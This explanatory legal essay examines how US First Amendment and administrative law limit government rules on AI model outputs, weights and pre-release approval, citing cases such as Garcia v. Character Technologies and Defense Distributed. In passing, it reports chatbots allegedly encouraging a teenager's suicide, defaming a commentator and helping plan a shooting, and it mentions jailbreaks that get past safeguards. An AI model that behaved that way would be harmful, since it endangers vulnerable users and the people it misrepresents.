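# Legal limits on government control of AI model outputs and on mandatory review before release

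## The government measures and the legal tests applied to them

Some government measures control what artificial intelligence (AI) models may produce, and others control whether or when developers may release them. In the United States, the First Amendment and administrative law limit this control. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech from government interference, so it is relevant to rules that affect text, images, code or published information. Administrative law requires federal agencies to stay within the powers Congress has given them and to follow the procedures it has set. Most of the legal disputes of 2025 and 2026 arose in the United States, over state laws on chatbots and training data and over federal efforts to hold back the most capable models.

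### How developers make and release a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws that use the idea often define it by the computing power used in training or by the model's performance in tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers build such models. They gather and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data, then run it through a neural network in a phase called pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the numbers that set the strength of its connections. These numbers, called model weights, make up the working model together with the network's architecture. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for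 instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests largely at this stage. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Customers rarely use a model such as GPT-5 directly. They usually use a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Many systems include filters that block harmful requests or answers, but no such safeguard is reliable alone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concedes that probably no company can yet make a model immune to "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting past its safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore adds monitoring to its filters. For its Fable 5 model, it keeps customer data for 30 days so that staff can study and stop attacks.

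A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells access through a website or programming interface can tighten a filter overnight, close an account or take the model offline. A company that publishes the weights gives up that control, because anyone can download them and run the model elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that publication makes decisions made in training irrevocable, and copies are hard to trace once different versions spread. A government that waits for harm to appear can still order a company to switch off a hosted model, but there is little it can order once the weights are public. Much of the case for acting before release rests on this difference, but in speech cases American courts are most suspicious of this kind of early action.

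A rule can apply to the model, to its outputs (the text, pictures or code it produces for a user), or to the documents that people at the company write about it, such as test reports, risk assessments and summaries of training data. People write these documents, so a duty to publish them clearly compels speech. It is much less certain whether a model's weights and outputs are speech. The first court to face the question about outputs said it was "not prepared" to call them speech at that stage, and the parties settled before the court gave a final answer (Lyons 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*).

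### Four kinds of government measure

Output limits are rules about what a model may or must produce. California's SB 1119, whose main duties begin on 1 July 2027, requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep companion chatbots from, among other things, encouraging minors to commit suicide, flattering them excessively or claiming to be human. This summary comes from *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, by the free-speech group FIRE, which opposes the law.

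Under a testing or disclosure mandate, a developer remains free to release its model but must test it or publish information about it. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including the data's sources and whether it contains personal information.

Under an approval requirement, a developer needs an official's permission before releasing a model. The closest American example is an export control directive of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models already in use. In response, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer until the Commerce Department withdrew the directive 18 days later.

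Officials can press a developer informally, without issuing a binding order. In April 2026 members of the Trump administration told Anthropic that they disagreed with its plan to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities (Lowenkron and Anderson, *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*, 2026). Voluntary schemes are also near the informal end of the range of government measures. Executive Order 14409, for example, invites developers to show certain models to the government before wider release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing.

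### How a court works through a First Amendment claim

The First Amendment binds governments, not companies, so a user has no constitutional claim against a developer that trains its chatbot to avoid a subject. A state statute, a prosecution or an agency's informal policy can give rise to a claim, as can an official who pressures a private company to silence someone else. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed the gun-rights group to pursue its claim that a state official had coerced regulated businesses into dropping it as a customer because of its advocacy.

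The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress, sets out the usual order of analysis, though courts vary it. A judge first asks whether the government is regulating speech or only conduct. Speech includes books, films and video games, the acts of creating and distributing them, and the editorial choices in compiling other people's material. If a rule restricts conduct that expresses nothing, the First Amendment may not apply.

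The judge then asks whether the speech is protected. Most speech is, except for a few historical categories that include fraud, defamation, obscenity, true threats and speech integral to a crime. A legislature may punish speech in these categories, but it may not punish only the threats or insults whose ideas it dislikes.

Courts next ask whether the rule is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the topic, idea or message expressed. Most cases depend on the answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023) shows how fine the distinction can be with two cases about street signs. One town treated "political" signs more harshly than "ideological" ones, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this was content-based. A city that restricted signs advertising something located elsewhere won in 2022 because its rule depended on where the sign stood, even though an inspector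 had to read the sign to apply it. A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to software in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022). It assumed that writing code is protected speech but treated a ban on distributing tools for breaking copy protection as content-neutral, because the ban concerned what the code does, not what it expresses.

Courts treat even a neutrally worded law as content-based if lawmakers passed it because they disagreed with a message. Laws that favour one opinion over another (viewpoint discrimination) are the least likely to be upheld, and courts sometimes strike them down without further analysis. Laws that force someone to say something are nearly always content-based, because they change what the person says.

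SB 1119 probably contains both content-based and content-neutral rules. Its ban on claiming to be human depends on what the chatbot says. The statute also requires a default setting that limits minors to two hours of use a day, which applies whatever the conversation is about.

The answer determines the level of scrutiny, which is the test the rule must pass. At each level, courts consider how important the government's aim is and how closely the rule fits it.

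| Level | When courts usually apply it | Aim required | Fit required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based rules | Compelling | The least restrictive means of reaching the aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral rules; limits on advertising and other commercial speech | Important or substantial, and unrelated to suppressing ideas | Not substantially broader than necessary, even if a milder rule exists |
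| *Zauderer* review, after a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising | Duties to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about one's own product or service | Adequate, such as preventing deception of consumers | Reasonably related to the aim and not unduly burdensome |
| Rational basis | Rules on conduct that expresses nothing | Legitimate | A rational connection |

Under strict and intermediate scrutiny, the government bears the burden of proof, and it rarely meets that burden under strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court has accepted national security and the protection of minors as compelling aims, and laws that fail usually do so because they restrict more speech than the aim requires or leave much of the problem unaddressed. The government must also show that the danger is real. For rules meant to prevent harm in advance, as most AI safety rules are, it must prove that the problem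 is serious and that the rule will materially help to solve it.

The litigation over California's AB 2013 shows how much depends on the level of scrutiny a court applies. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, argues that the duty to describe its training data deserves strict scrutiny. The state would then have to show that no milder rule could inform consumers as well, a test few disclosure laws of any kind could survive. In March 2026 a federal trial judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law. He applied intermediate scrutiny because he considered the required summary commercial speech, since it helps buyers choose between models. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints his reasoning. On appeal, California and its supporters are asking for rational basis review, according to Transformer's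 *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

Judge Bernal's decision is also only an estimate of who is likely to win, because the company had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while the case goes on.

### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops expression before it happens. Ordinarily, the state seeks a penalty after a person has spoken, in a proceeding where the speaker can raise a defence. The classic example of a prior restraint is the printing licence system in 16th- and 17th-century England, under which the authorities decided what could be printed and who could print and sell it. A court order against publication is also a prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified study because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying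 such an order.

Courts presume that a prior restraint is invalid, but the presumption is not absolute. The Supreme Court has upheld content-neutral permits for events in public parks if clear standards guide the official and a court can review the decision. States also license businesses and professions for health and safety reasons unrelated to censorship. A scheme that judges content or gives officials wide discretion needs stronger protections, including a requirement that the government promptly go to court to justify any refusal.

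Of the four kinds of measure, approval before release is the most open to challenge under this doctrine. It counts as a prior restraint if releasing a model is speech, and otherwise looks more like licensing a product. Disclosure duties do not stop anyone from publishing. Informal pressure can have the same effect as a formal ban. The Supreme Court has recognised that a scheme raises similar concerns if, in practice, it makes people consult an agency before they speak.

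### Facial and as-applied challenges

A challenger must also decide how much of a law to attack. In an as-applied challenge, a company argues that the law is unconstitutional in its own case, and a win usually protects that company alone. In a facial challenge, the company argues that the law is invalid as written, and a win can end enforcement against everyone.

Facial challenges are hard to win because the challenger must normally show that the law has no valid applications, or hardly any. Speech cases allow a somewhat easier test called overbreadth, which invalidates a law if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate uses. The Supreme Court used this test in 2010 to strike down a ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty, because the wording also covered hunting videos.

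*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over state laws on how social media platforms moderate posts, made facial challenges more laborious. The lower courts had looked mainly at the laws' best-known applications. The Supreme Court sent the cases back and told the lower courts to work out everything the laws cover, test each kind of application, and weigh the unconstitutional applications against the rest. A facial challenge to an AI statute that covers many products and imposes several duties would require the same analysis. A developer whose facial challenge fails can still challenge the statute as applied to it.

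A law can also be challenged as too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance against groups behaving in a manner "annoying" to passers-by, because people differ in what annoys them. FIRE raises a similar objection to SB 1119, asking how anyone is to know which praise is "excessive".

### Whether the agency has the power to act

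Federal agencies must comply with administrative law as well as the constitutional limits that apply to any government. An agency has only the authority that a statute gives it, and under the major questions doctrine it needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic or political importance. It must also follow the proper procedure. To make a binding rule, an agency must ordinarily publish a proposal, consider public comments and give its reasons, and a court can set aside an arbitrary result.

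Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine schemes that would require government approval before a developer releases a frontier model. They expect such a scheme to survive the First Amendment, even if models count as protected speech, because an approval process can include the safeguards that courts demand. But they also conclude that Congress would first have to pass a new statute, so the Commerce Department could not impose the requirement under its present powers. Their First Amendment prediction is more doubtful than their conclusion about authority, given the presumption against prior restraints. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents the analysis as a starting point for later work.

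A measure can also be authorized by statute and still violate the First Amendment. Congress passed a law against burning the American flag, but in *United States v. Eichman* (1990) the Supreme Court rejected a prosecution under it because the law's purpose was to suppress a message. Congress can fix a lack of agency authority by passing a law, but it can't fix a First Amendment violation that way. State legislatures don't need a grant of power from Congress, so opponents of state frontier-model laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act must rely mainly on the Constitution or on a conflicting federal law.

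## Whether model outputs, weights and code are protected speech

A court applies strict or intermediate scrutiny only if a measure restricts speech. Whether an AI measure does so depends on what it restricts: the text or pictures a model produces, the code programmers write to build and run it, or the weights that training produces. Since the 1990s, American courts have debated whether code is speech. They have only begun to consider outputs, and most of the debate about weights has been among scholars.

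### Whose speech an output might be

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so anyone who claims First Amendment protection for its answers has to name a person or company whose rights a restriction would violate. Lawyers have proposed the developer, the reader, and the user who writes with the model's help.

The developer's claim to speech protection rests on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court sent the dispute over Florida's and Texas's social media laws back to the lower courts. A majority also said that choosing which posts to carry and how to arrange them is expressive activity, much like editing a newspaper or organising a parade. Barthold (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. A developer shapes what the model tends to produce by selecting the training data, deciding which answers to reward and setting the guardrails.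 When Google's Gemini generated images of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis in early 2024, people blamed Google, and Google changed the system.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, was less sure that this reasoning covers every kind of automation. If a platform's staff decide to exclude a message and write an algorithm to find it, the algorithm carries out their choice. Barrett asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if the staff instead tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and leave the judgement to the model. Barthold replies that the law has never required that much. The Supreme Court protected the organisers of a Boston parade in 1995 although they let almost anyone march and didn't edit the marchers' themes. Jackson Pollock's paintings are also accepted as expression, though he couldn't have known where each drop would land.

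The Gemini episode shows that a developer controls a model's tendencies, but not that the company means each sentence. A developer therefore has a good claim against a law that overrides a tendency it chose, such as an order to present history from a particular political angle. Its claim is weaker for an answer that its staff never foresaw and had trained the model to avoid. *Moody* may also matter less when a lawsuit attacks a product's design. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that in June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor, reasoning that *Moody* hadn't addressed liability for design features.

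A claim based on readers' rights doesn't require the developer to have intended any message. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a federal law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it, because the law burdened the addressee's rights. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it refused to let a city punish booksellers for obscene books whose contents they didn't know, because booksellers under that threat would stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. Barthold considers the right to receive information the best ground for protecting outputs. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reached a similar view in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They accept that developers may have rights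 in what their models produce, but put more weight on users' rights to listen and to speak.

These precedents have limits. Humans wrote the propaganda in *Lamont* and the book in *Smith*. The Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the counterpart of someone's right to speak, and sometimes as valuable in itself, so both sides can cite the Court. It has also recognised the right and still ruled for the government, as in 1972, when it accepted that American academics had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist but let the government refuse him a visa. Still, *Lamont* is hard to reconcile with the view that a reader's right depends on a speaker with rights of their own, because the Court decided the case without asking whether the Chinese publisher had any.

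Users also speak for themselves with a model's help. If a candidate asks a chatbot for a speech, edits it and delivers it, the words are the candidate's own, and a law forbidding the speech would restrict the candidate just as it would if a human aide had written the draft. This part of Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's argument is hard to dispute, but it covers only text that a user adopts. When someone asks when the Berlin Wall fell and just reads the answer, the user's only speech is the question.

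Law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no one with First Amendment rights communicates when a model produces an answer. The model has no rights. The developer built it to be able to produce almost any idea, including ideas the company has never considered or would reject, so the answer is no more the developer's expression than a child's remarks are the parents'. The answer isn't the user's expression either, just as a friend's reply to a question isn't the expression of the person who asked. Salib would still give outputs some First Amendment protection because people use models to learn and to write, but only the lesser protection that courts give to activities and tools that make speech possible.

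The choice between these theories matters more for safety rules than for open political censorship. Barthold imagines a president who requires models to agree that the 2020 election was stolen. Such an order would very likely fail under Salib's theory too, since even intermediate scrutiny requires an aim unrelated to suppressing ideas. The theories differ more over a law that forbids models to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. If the explanation is fully protected speech, the law is content-based and faces strict scrutiny. Under Salib's theory, the government could defend the law more easily, because it would be regulating a tool for a reason unrelated to anyone's opinions.

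### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in 2024 after talking with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users converse with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida that October. She claimed, among other things, that the app was a defective product. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case at the outset, arguing that the characters' words were speech and that users had a right to receive them.

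The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports the company's argument that the words were "pure speech", so nobody had to prove an intended message. Garcia's lawyers answered that speech requires intention, which a machine lacks. A law clinic at the University of Colorado, TLPC, supported Garcia with a comparison to copyright, which also denies protection to works without a human author. The comparison is limited because copyright exists to reward authors, whereas the First Amendment also protects readers.

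Conway ruled on the motion in May 2025. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young male customers. She also agreed that the usual test for an intended message applies to conduct, such as burning a flag, and not to ordinary words. But she held that even pure speech must be expressive, and that the company hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) were expressive. Its lawyers had compared the characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects, without showing how the two are relevantly similar. Conway also thought that Character.AI's output looked more like the case Barrett raised in *Moody* in which a company leaves the decision to a model. She therefore declined, for the time being, to treat the output as speech.

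Conway did not hold that outputs lack protection, and she could have returned to the issue once the parties had gathered evidence about how the company built and trained its characters. She also did not need to decide what level of scrutiny would apply if the outputs were speech. She allowed the product claims only where they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not ideas the characters expressed. Some of Garcia's case might therefore have survived even if she had ruled that the conversations were speech.

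The order drew a lot of criticism. The law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) treats the line about strung-together words as a sign of the court's confusion, but also finds the company's own First Amendment role unclear because the company claimed to be neither the listener nor the publisher. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) objects that Conway's short analysis left out most of the people whose rights were at stake. That objection identifies the order's weakest step. Barrett's question, whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it delegates to a model, was about the speaker. But the company was relying on listeners' rights, as Conway had just ruled it could, and whether a human chose the words doesn't settle whether a reader has a right to see them.

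No appeals court reviewed the reasoning. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle this and several related suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Other judges may find Conway's order persuasive, but a trial court's ruling doesn't bind them.

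Courts will have many chances to consider the question. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. In October 2026, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University was still arguing in federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

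The issue also arises in a Delaware defamation case, in which the conservative commentator Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI falsely told users he had a criminal record and had been accused of sexual assault. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) recounts. She found that Starbuck had alleged enough facts to show publication to third parties, including the AI's "admission" that it had given false statements to 2,843,917 users. Google called that figure unreliable, but a Delaware judge must accept any conceivable allegation at this stage.

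Because defamation is unprotected, Starbuck can win without any ruling on whether accurate outputs are protected. But a defamation claim presupposes that the outputs conveyed something about him to readers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's words express nothing. A developer that relies on the editorial theory claims its model's answers as its own expression, which makes it easier for people like Starbuck to hold it responsible for them.

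### Source code and the gun files

Programmers write source code in languages that people can read, and other software translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) traces the leading cases on whether code is speech to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. Export rules required a licence before he could share it, and the State Department refused to license either the source code or an academic paper describing the method.

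A federal trial court ruled for Bernstein on both, and suggested that even object code was a protected language. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for him but limited its ruling to source code. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the program could do. The panel replied that source code still had value to human readers even though a machine could use it. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never produced a ruling because, according to Rozenshtein, the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his work. Lawyers and programmers still cite *Bernstein* for the slogan that code is speech, although the panel's opinion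 has no legal force.

Two later appeals court decisions do have force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that it covered the code of a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs, but still upheld an order against distributing the program. The court reasoned that the order targeted the program's ability to unlock discs and only incidentally affected communication between programmers. The *Bernstein* panel had rejected this kind of argument. Under *Corley*, code has some protection, but usually not enough to defeat a well-drafted rule about what a program does.

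The most recent decision makes it harder to show that the First Amendment covers code at all. The company Defense Distributed publishes files from which a 3D printer can make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who lacks a manufacturer's licence. In February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) wrote for the court that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company had listed many kinds of file, from plain text to files ready for a printer, but had not said enough about how anyone used them to express anything. It had declined the trial judge's invitation to add those facts.

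Defense Distributed lost because of what it left out of its complaint, so a better-prepared challenger might get further. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improves technology companies' chances if judges find their code expressive. The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case, according to the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) docket. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", and argued that the appeals courts now disagree.

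The Second and Third Circuits distinguished expression from function at different stages of their analysis. In the Third Circuit, code that nobody uses or means to use for expression gets no First Amendment review, so a challenger in New Jersey can lose before a judge considers why the state passed its law. The Second Circuit first accepted that the code was expressive, then asked whether the government was targeting the ideas in the code or the effect of running it.

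The law seems to need some threshold for what counts as speech. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, pointed out that *Junger*'s reasoning would protect almost anything. The best way to teach someone how a padlock works is to hand over the padlock, but that doesn't make a padlock speech. Kerr's objection also applies to the right to receive information. People can learn from any object they are allowed to examine, so without some definition of information, the right would cover padlocks too.

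### Model weights

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that weights are functional because they chiefly serve to make a computer carry out a task. Courts protected source code in *Bernstein* and *Junger* because people read it to learn from each other, but nobody reads weights that way. A typical model has billions of them, and an expert reading them would learn almost nothing without running the model or analysing it with other software. Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights are scientific data, which may be protected even when it is unreadable in raw form. He answers that people mainly use weights to operate a model, not to describe the world.

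He allows two exceptions. First, a limit on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model. Similarly, a government couldn't ban the sale of a video game on the ground that its object code isn't speech, because the ban would stop people from playing the game. Second, the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, though the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

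In a later article with Salib and Doni Bloomfield, Rozenshtein added that no human being writes the weights either. Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia Law School, disputes both points in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He concedes that the algorithms that run a model are mostly instructions, which governments can regulate fairly freely. But he argues that a language model's weights are data encoding a large body of human speech that the developer selected and arranged. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He responds to the objection that people can't read weights by pointing out that nobody can read the etchings on a CD-ROM or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either, though both carry speech.

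The comparison with a disc is imperfect because a player recovers a recording that somebody chose to put on the disc, while a language model produces new sentences that may appear nowhere in its training data. Paradis acknowledges this difference but says that existing doctrine gives no reason to care about it. That was a fair reading in 2024, but the gun-files decision now provides a reason in at least one circuit, because it requires facts about how people use or intend to use a file for expression. A group that trained a small model to embody a political philosophy, and published it to make a point, could probably provide such facts. A company releasing a general-purpose model would find that harder, though it could point to researchers who publish and study weights in their scientific work.

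Even if Paradis is right that weights are speech, his conclusion that laws about a model's size deserve strict scrutiny doesn't easily follow. A training-compute threshold applies to the Fox model and the MSNBC model alike. Unless lawmakers picked the threshold to burden a viewpoint, a court could treat it as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. Paradis's argument is more persuasive against rules on what developers may include in their training data, since those would interfere directly with the selection he describes.

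In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the legal status of weights unclear and recommends that any licensing scheme for them include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible advice for a legislature, because a scheme could violate the First Amendment even if a court decided that weights are not protected speech. Most people use hosted models and never need the weights. If users have a right to receive a model's answers, an order that keeps a hosted model offline restricts speech whatever the legal status of its weights. A ban on publishing weights that left the same model available through a website would burden users much less, although it would still hinder people who want to modify the model or run it privately.

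### One model doing three jobs

Suppose a charity's treasurer uses the same model for three tasks. The treasurer first asks it what caused the 1973 oil crisis, for an article in the charity's newsletter, and then has it write a program that sorts donation records. Finally, the model acts as an agent, meaning it takes steps on the treasurer's behalf, and pays a $4,000 invoice from the charity's bank account.

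The history answer has the best claim to protection. The treasurer wants information on a public subject and will reuse some of it in an article under the treasurer's own name. The developer's choice of sources also affects how the answer treats the oil companies and the Arab governments. Salib would still deny that the answer is anyone's protected speech until the treasurer adopts it. Mistakes in the answer wouldn't necessarily weaken the claim. FIRE describes a case in which a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on it. The book had wrongly listed a species as edible. Product liability law covers a book whose binding explodes and injures someone, but it doesn't cover the ideas in the book.

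For the donation program, the claim depends on what the treasurer and the government each do. If the treasurer reads the source code to learn how to sort records, the code conveys ideas much as Bernstein's did. If the model writes the program and runs it without anyone reading it, the program begins to resemble the purely functional code that the Third Circuit left outside the First Amendment. The developer's editorial claim is also weaker, since the company is unlikely to have a view on how charities should sort their records. If a state bans programs that copy donors' bank details without consent, *Corley* suggests that the ban targets what the software does, even if someone finds the code instructive.

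The payment has the weakest claim to First Amendment protection. The agent sends the bank's computer an account number and an amount, but the purpose of that text is to move money. A rule that a person must approve any automated transfer above $1,000 would apply regardless of the words the agent used, and it would not suppress any ideas. FIRE, which defends broad protection for AI outputs, accepts that a system acting as an agent may not raise the same First Amendment issues as one providing information. Before paying, though, the agent might write the treasurer a note explaining why the invoice looks genuine. The note is information for a human reader, so a law dictating its contents would raise the same questions as one dictating the history answer.

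## Rules on what a model may say

If a court accepts that a model's answers have at least some First Amendment protection, it must then classify the rule that limits them. Most output limits are content-based under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, the 2015 case on street signs. A ban on discussing suicide methods with children, for example, is content-based because it applies to a particular topic. A ban on praising terrorist groups is also viewpoint-based, because it depends on the opinion expressed. A limit on how long a minor may chat, such as SB 1119's two-hour default, is probably content-neutral.

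Governments often try to avoid strict scrutiny by describing a limit on speech as a limit on conduct. California did so when defending a law that forbids employers to punish workers for skipping meetings about the employer's religious or political opinions. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument in October 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California's Captive Audience Ban on Ice* (2026). The court applied strict scrutiny because no one could tell whether an employer had broken the law without looking at what the employer had said. A developer could challenge a rule against "harmful design" on the same ground if officials can detect the harm only by reading transcripts. That challenge might not succeed, since the city won the 2022 case on signs even though its inspectors had to read them.

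The identity of the speaker or audience can also matter. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in drug marketing, although researchers could still get them. The Court objected that Vermont had burdened truthful information because of its content and who wanted to use it. A statute that let models explain a laboratory technique to university staff but not to hobbyists would invite the same objection. *Sorrell* also confirms that a rule about conduct may incidentally restrict speech. For example, a ban on hiring by race can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign.

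### Speech without protection

A content-based rule can avoid strict scrutiny if it covers only speech in the historical categories that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Five of them matter most for models.

| Category | What the government or claimant must usually show | Example involving a model |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement | The speaker intended to cause lawless action, and the words were likely to cause it imminently | An agitator uses a cloned voice to urge a crowd to storm the building in front of it |
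| Speech integral to crime | The words carry out a crime or form part of it | A user has a model write and send ransom demands |
| Child sexual abuse material | The image shows a real child in sexual conduct | A user alters a real child's photograph |
| Fraud | Someone knowingly lied to a person who relied on the lie and suffered a loss | A scammer imitates a grandson's voice to ask for money |
| Defamation | A false statement of fact harmed someone's reputation, and the speaker was at fault | A chatbot tells users that an innocent man has a criminal record |

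Most of these categories depend on someone's state of mind, and a model doesn't legally have one. A user who asks a model to write a ransom demand clearly has criminal intent, but the company that built the model usually doesn't. The categories therefore apply more easily to people who misuse models than to developers.

They also leave out some of the speech that worries legislators most. A chatbot that spends several months encouraging a lonely teenager to commit suicide probably isn't inciting imminent lawless action, partly because suicide is generally not a crime. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled in the case of a nurse who had gone online to persuade strangers to kill themselves. It struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, even where the assistance consists of words. A chatbot rule with the same wording would probably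 also need to distinguish encouraging or advising suicide from assisting it.

The unprotected category of child sexual abuse material is also narrower than its name suggests. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on "virtual" child pornography because making the images involved no abuse of a child. Prosecutors can still bring charges over wholly generated images if the images are obscene, and several appeals courts have held that the First Amendment does not protect altered photographs of real, identifiable children.

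Legislatures can't fill these gaps by declaring a new category of unprotected speech. In *United States v. Stevens*, the 2010 case on depictions of animal cruelty, the government proposed that courts decide whether to protect a kind of speech by weighing its value against its harm to society. The Court called this "startling and dangerous". Under that test, a majority could remove protection from any speech it considered worthless enough. The Court instead recognises only categories that American law has traditionally left unprotected. It accepted that there might be traditional categories it had not yet identified, but a year later it refused to recognise one for violent video games. In 2012 it also refused to treat lies as unprotected merely because they are false. A state that tried to make "AI misinformation" an unprotected category would have the same difficulty.

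*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) concludes that nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images and AI-generated political falsehoods mostly remain protected because no existing exception fits them. Mei considers this a serious failure of the doctrine, which risks becoming "a generalized veto on governance itself". Legislatures probably have more room than this suggests. In 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a law against sharing private sexual images without consent and upheld it because it was narrow. The court did not assume a new category of unprotected speech to reach that result.

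### Election deepfakes

The clearest rulings on AI-specific output limits concern deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated recordings or images. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire under the name Mr Reagan, published a video, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom of California denounced it and in September signed two bills on such material. Kohls sued the day Newsom signed them, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

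One of the laws, AB 2839, banned people from distributing election material with "materially deceptive" audio or video of a candidate doing or saying something they hadn't, if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fake images of election officials and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. The ban began 120 days before an election and applied only to people who acted knowingly and with malice, as Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* explains. Satire was exempt if it carried a disclaimer in a prescribed format. Anyone who received the banned material could sue.

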